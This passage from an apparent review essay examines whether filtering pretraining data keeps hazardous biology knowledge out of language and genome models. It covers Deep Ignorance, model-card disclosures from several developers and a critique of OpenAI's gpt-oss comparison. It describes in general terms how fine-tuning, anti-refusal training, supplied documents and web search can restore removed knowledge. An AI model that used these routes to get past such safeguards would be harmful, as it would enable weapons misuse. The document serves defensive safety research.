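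Fine-tuning on harmless text gave clearer evidence of whether knowledge was missing. The filtered models scored the same on the biology questions after training on Wikipedia articles, so they had apparently never learned the relevant knowledge. The scores of models protected by circuit breaking rose quickly, so those models must have kept the knowledge in their parameters.

The resistance to fine-tuning is modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands. They expect the shortage of good data to be the larger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. But a stronger model might need less of it, and nobody has measured how much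 a model far larger than theirs would need.

In Rathi and Radford's experiments on medical text, document filtering was less resistant to fine-tuning. Their largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's loss as a model edited with RMU did. Token removal was much more resistant, but developers are more likely to filter whole documents.

The two studies seem to disagree about how durable document filtering is, which may be because they measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggested that a model's loss on medical papers can fall quickly once it picks up their style. Answering specific questions requires the facts themselves, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked many of those after 305 million tokens. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differed in their subjects and models. A developer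 who reports that a filtered model "resists fine-tuning" should still say whether that refers to its loss or its answers.

Restoring knowledge can also be useful. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training. They suggest that a developer could therefore add the removed material later, at reasonable cost, to make a full version for trusted users and give the public the filtered one.

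### Information supplied while the model is in use

A model doesn't have to remember a fact if it can read it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the text, so the two safeguards together were not enough for an open-weight model.

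The test mostly measures reading comprehension, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Planning an experiment from several papers that partly contradict each other is much harder. Weak models may also fail at simpler uses of the text they are given. When Rathi and Radford's filtered models had medical terms in their prompts, they repeated the terms but almost always used them incorrectly. But these models were small and had almost no medical vocabulary, and a larger model could probably look up the definitions too.

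Much of the text filtered out of a web corpus is probably still online, so a model with a search tool could find it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model adds little, because the user could run the same search. The two trials with novices gave conflicting evidence on this. In the laboratory, people with only the internet did about as well as those with AI, but on the computer-based tasks they did far worse, so search alone was not enough to match AI there. However, the models in the computer-based study also had unfiltered knowledge of biology, and the results don't show how much of their advantage came from memory and how much from finding and explaining information.

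A test on a real robot in *ABC-Bench* illustrates how little a model may need to remember. *ABC-Bench* gave OpenAI's o4-mini the manufacturer's instructions for joining pieces of DNA, the starting concentrations, and photographs of the equipment. The model had to work out the volumes of liquid to transfer. Removing the instructions from its training data would have made little difference, because they were in the prompt.

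When a model has to look up hazardous information, developers who run it on their own servers have more chances to intervene. Rathi and Radford point out that a model that has to search for this information and reason about it in writing leaves more text for a monitoring system to check. Developers can also block certain sources for most users and open them to approved researchers.

Evidence that a model is ignorant of a subject does not establish that a system built on it is incapable of a dangerous task. Closed-book tests can provide evidence of ignorance, and the evidence from *Deep Ignorance* is fairly strong for the knowledge that WMDP covers. To support a claim of incapacity, a developer would have to give the filtered and unfiltered models the same search tools, documents, and practical tasks, and show that the filtered one still fails. For an open-weight model, the tests would also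 have to include tools and fine-tuning that other people might add after release.

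## What released models trained on filtered data show

Several companies have released models trained on pretraining data that they filtered for safety. These models are much larger than those in the retraining experiments, so testers can give them practical tasks that a 6.9-billion-parameter model would fail with or without the removed data. But developers seldom report a second version trained on the unfiltered data, so it is hard to tell how much difference the filtering made.

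If a released model trained on filtered data does well on a test of hazardous knowledge, then filtering did not prevent it from answering such questions. Either the filter left that knowledge in the data or the model worked it out from other text. A low score is much weaker evidence that filtering made the difference, since the model might have scored just as low without the filter.

### What developers have disclosed

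In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half, which reduced the amount of ordinary biology in the data.

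The model card does not describe how the filters work. A researcher interviewed for Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) called the leading companies "incredibly secretive" about whether they filter at all.

Google discloses even less about its open model Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, intended to make harmful output less likely. The policies it lists cover hate speech, sexual content, private information and bad medical advice as well as dangerous instructions, so weapons knowledge was at most one target among many. Gemma-3 4B scored 61.0% on WMDP's biology questions, while the larger unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 52.8%. This comparison doesn't show what effect Google's filter had, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

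Meta says its protections for the 2026 model Muse Spark begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists cleaning, filtering, summarising and rating the data, and measures to keep out illegal content, but does not mention hazardous biology. Most virology papers are legal, so a filter for illegal content would leave them in.

Anthropic has published a comparison with an unfiltered twin, in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, though only for models of unspecified "medium" size.

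### High scores despite filtering

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, compares Muse Spark with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and with models from other companies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two parts of WMDP and on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | Virology troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
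| Muse Spark | 88.4 | 85.6 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1 | 85.6 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.9 | 77.1 | 26.1 |

For the WMDP questions, Meta used a version of Muse Spark without alignment training, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. After correcting for guessing, a score of 88.4% means that it knew about 85% of the biology answers:

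(88.4 − 25) / 75 ≈ 0.85

The same calculation gives 20% for the strong-filter model in *Deep Ignorance*. Muse Spark still acquired most of the knowledge that WMDP measures, whatever Meta's filter removed.

Meta also gave the model 16 tasks likely to hold up somebody trying to make or use a biological weapon. The model had no search engine or other tools, so it had to rely on what it had learned. It earned at least half the available points on 8 of the tasks. Meta concluded that the filtered model would count as "high risk" for chemical and biological threats without further safeguards. Meta's safety case therefore depends on the refusals and monitoring it added before release.

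The filter may have helped despite these results. An unfiltered Muse Spark might have succeeded at 12 of the tasks instead of 8. WMDP would probably not have revealed the difference, because all five models in the table score between 85.9% and 90.1% on its biology questions. Llama 4 Maverick is 2.5 points behind Muse Spark on those questions, but nearly 24 points behind on virology troubleshooting. A filter could likewise weaken a strong model's practical skill while hardly changing its WMDP score.

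The gpt-oss results are also mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments, every model that OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40%, including gpt-oss-120b. On questions about laboratory procedures that experts had written up from their own work and that are not available online, every model fell short of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The filter may not explain the second result. OpenAI's o3, the best of the models tested, also fell short, so the questions may have been hard for models of that time.

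Later training can also produce a low score. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, which might be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Wallace and colleagues then trained it to stop refusing, use a web browser, and do better at biology. The resulting model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

### A worked comparison of gpt-oss and o4-mini

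Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of having less biology data. They had no version of gpt-oss trained on the full amount, so they used o4-mini, another OpenAI model, as a substitute. The two models do about equally well on difficult mathematics and science questions, but OpenAI had halved the biology datasets for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. If biology data mattered, o4-mini should have done better on biology. The researchers gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison.

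The two models performed similarly on the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect and that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

The difference between the two models' biology scores has two parts:

difference in score = effect of halving the data + effect of everything else

A difference of zero would mean the halving had no effect only if the other differences between the models cancel out. Wallace and colleagues assume that they do, because the models are about equal on general tests. But OpenAI's model card shows gpt-oss-120b behind o4-mini on some general tests, namely SimpleQA (short factual questions), PersonQA (facts about people) and a translated version of MMLU.

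Suppose both models score 60% on a biology test. The 60% figure is invented, but the other scores in the table are OpenAI's. Each row uses a different general test to predict what gpt-oss would have scored if it had been trained on the full biology data. For SimpleQA, the prediction is 60% × 16.8 / 23.4 ≈ 43%.

| Test used for the prediction | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | Predicted biology score | Apparent effect of halving |
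|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 16.8 | 23.4 | 43 | +17 |
| PersonQA | 29.8 | 35.6 | 50 | +10 |
| MMLU in 14 languages | 81.3 | 85.2 | 57 | +3 |

All three rows imply that halving the biology data made the model better at biology, which is hard to believe. But on a test of health conversations, gpt-oss-120b did much better than o4-mini. A prediction based on that test would put the biology score above 60%, which would suggest that the halving made the model worse at biology. The apparent effect depends on which test is used for the prediction, and the data don't show which test is right.

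Several differences between the models could explain the results. OpenAI attributes the lower factual scores to size, since smaller models contain less knowledge about the world. It also trained gpt-oss mainly on science, technology, code and general knowledge, and the extra science text may have made up for some of the missing biology. On the long questions about biological threats, both OpenAI models could search the web for facts they had not learned in training.

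Even a perfect comparison would have tested only the halving. If a dataset loses a random half of its documents, a fact that appears in ten of them disappears completely with a probability of

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. OpenAI may also have kept every document and simply shown each one half as often, in which case no fact disappeared. Neither change resembles a filter that aims to remove every document on a subject. The comparison may not have tested OpenAI's actual filters at all. If the developers of o4-mini used the same GPT-4o filters, both models lacked the same hazardous documents.

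Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. That follows fairly well for the kind of text that OpenAI cut by half, but not for the documents it removed. They acknowledge as a limitation that putting the filtered documents back might make the model more capable than their own fine-tuning did. They didn't test this, although they simulated an attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars.

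OpenAI could estimate the effect of the documents it removed from gpt-oss's training data without pretraining a new model. It could train one copy of gpt-oss on those documents and another on the same amount of harmless biology, then compare the two. Like other fine-tuning experiments, this one might exaggerate what the documents contribute in pretraining, but it would at least use the documents that were actually removed.

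OpenAI could also easily afford to train a true twin of the smaller model. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $8.4 million at the $4 per hour used earlier. The 20-billion-parameter model took just over a tenth of that, so an unfiltered version would cost roughly $900,000, far more than a run in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Why comparing more models doesn't help much

Differences between individual models often don't average out over a large collection, as König and colleagues explain using release date as their main example. Newer models need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures may be one reason, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmarks. A survey that ignores the data would overestimate how much the architectures contributed.

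The same kind of error could also occur in the other direction. If filtered models tend to be newer, they will probably do better on WMDP than older unfiltered ones, and filtering will appear in the survey to increase hazardous knowledge. A researcher could correct for release date, but would also need to correct for the rest of the training data, which companies often keep secret.

Adding models from more developers also mixes different filters. Meta, Google and OpenAI all report "filtering", but one company may remove illegal content while another removes papers on dangerous viruses. The average effect across their models would be a poor estimate of the effect of any particular filter.

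### The disagreement over precision

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has said that the positive results from his team and from Anthropic are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He didn't cite a document for the OpenAI results. The most likely source is the comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, which appeared in the same month as the two positive studies. If so, the results conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien's team removed nearly all the text that their filter could find and compared the filtered model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, whereas OpenAI halved some datasets and compared its filtered model with a different model.

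Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, raised a more serious challenge in 2026. Wei wrote that the company had considered filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons but decided not to rely on it. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on the models' abilities. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei expected that a filter strong enough to make the models unhelpful for weapons work would have to remove a great deal of ordinary biology and chemistry, making them much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, partly because it can update them quickly.

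O'Brien replied that Wei's account was valuable but not detailed enough to settle whether a filter can preserve useful biology knowledge. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple keyword list or several stages of filtering, whether it had tested the models with exam questions or practical tasks, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked what had replaced the removed text. In his own team's work, replacing the flagged documents with general biology text had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

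The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because they answer different questions. The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported is good evidence that filtering has an effect, but it amounted to only 2.9 points on WMDP. A company that has to bring a very capable model below a danger threshold could reasonably call the same effect small. Muse Spark illustrates the difference, since even a 33% cut in its above-chance biology score would leave it at

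25 + 0.67 × 63.4 ≈ 67%

which is still well above the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*.

They also have different products in mind. Anthropic runs its models on its own servers, where it can monitor them, and it needs that monitoring even with filtering if a model can look up what the filter removed. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor it after release, so keeping knowledge out of the weights is more useful there, as O'Brien points out. Like Rathi and Radford, he proposes that companies hosting their models offer two versions. More than 99% of users would get the filtered one, and registered biologists would get the other. That would hinder science less, but only if the filtered version is much less capable of harm.

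Wei published no scores, so outsiders can't check how much useful biology Anthropic's filters removed for each point of hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports such figures, but for models that are much weaker at biology than Anthropic's. So neither side of the argument offers the crucial measurement, which is this tradeoff in a model strong enough to be dangerous.

### Genome models without certain viruses

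Some developers of biological models also leave out hazardous data. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

Filtering sequence data should be easier than filtering web text. Databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so the developer doesn't need a classifier to guess each document's topic. But the model still learns from the many remaining organisms, and some of what it learns may apply to viruses.

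In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson examine how far data filtering can be trusted as a safeguard. They are most concerned about models like Evo 2, because anyone can download and modify them. A shortage of data would also hinder attackers less than it would with text models. O'Brien's team expected attackers to struggle to collect good documents on biological threats, but scientists openly share many viral genomes for research and public health.

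Evo 2's results are hard to interpret for the same reason as gpt-oss's. If Evo 2 predicts the excluded viruses poorly, the cause could be the exclusion, or those viruses could be hard for any model to predict. Maiwald and colleagues had also trained a model on the unfiltered data, and only by comparing the two could they tell that their protein filter mattered much more for HIV's family than for influenza's. With only the filtered model, a tester might have attributed poor results on both families to the filter.
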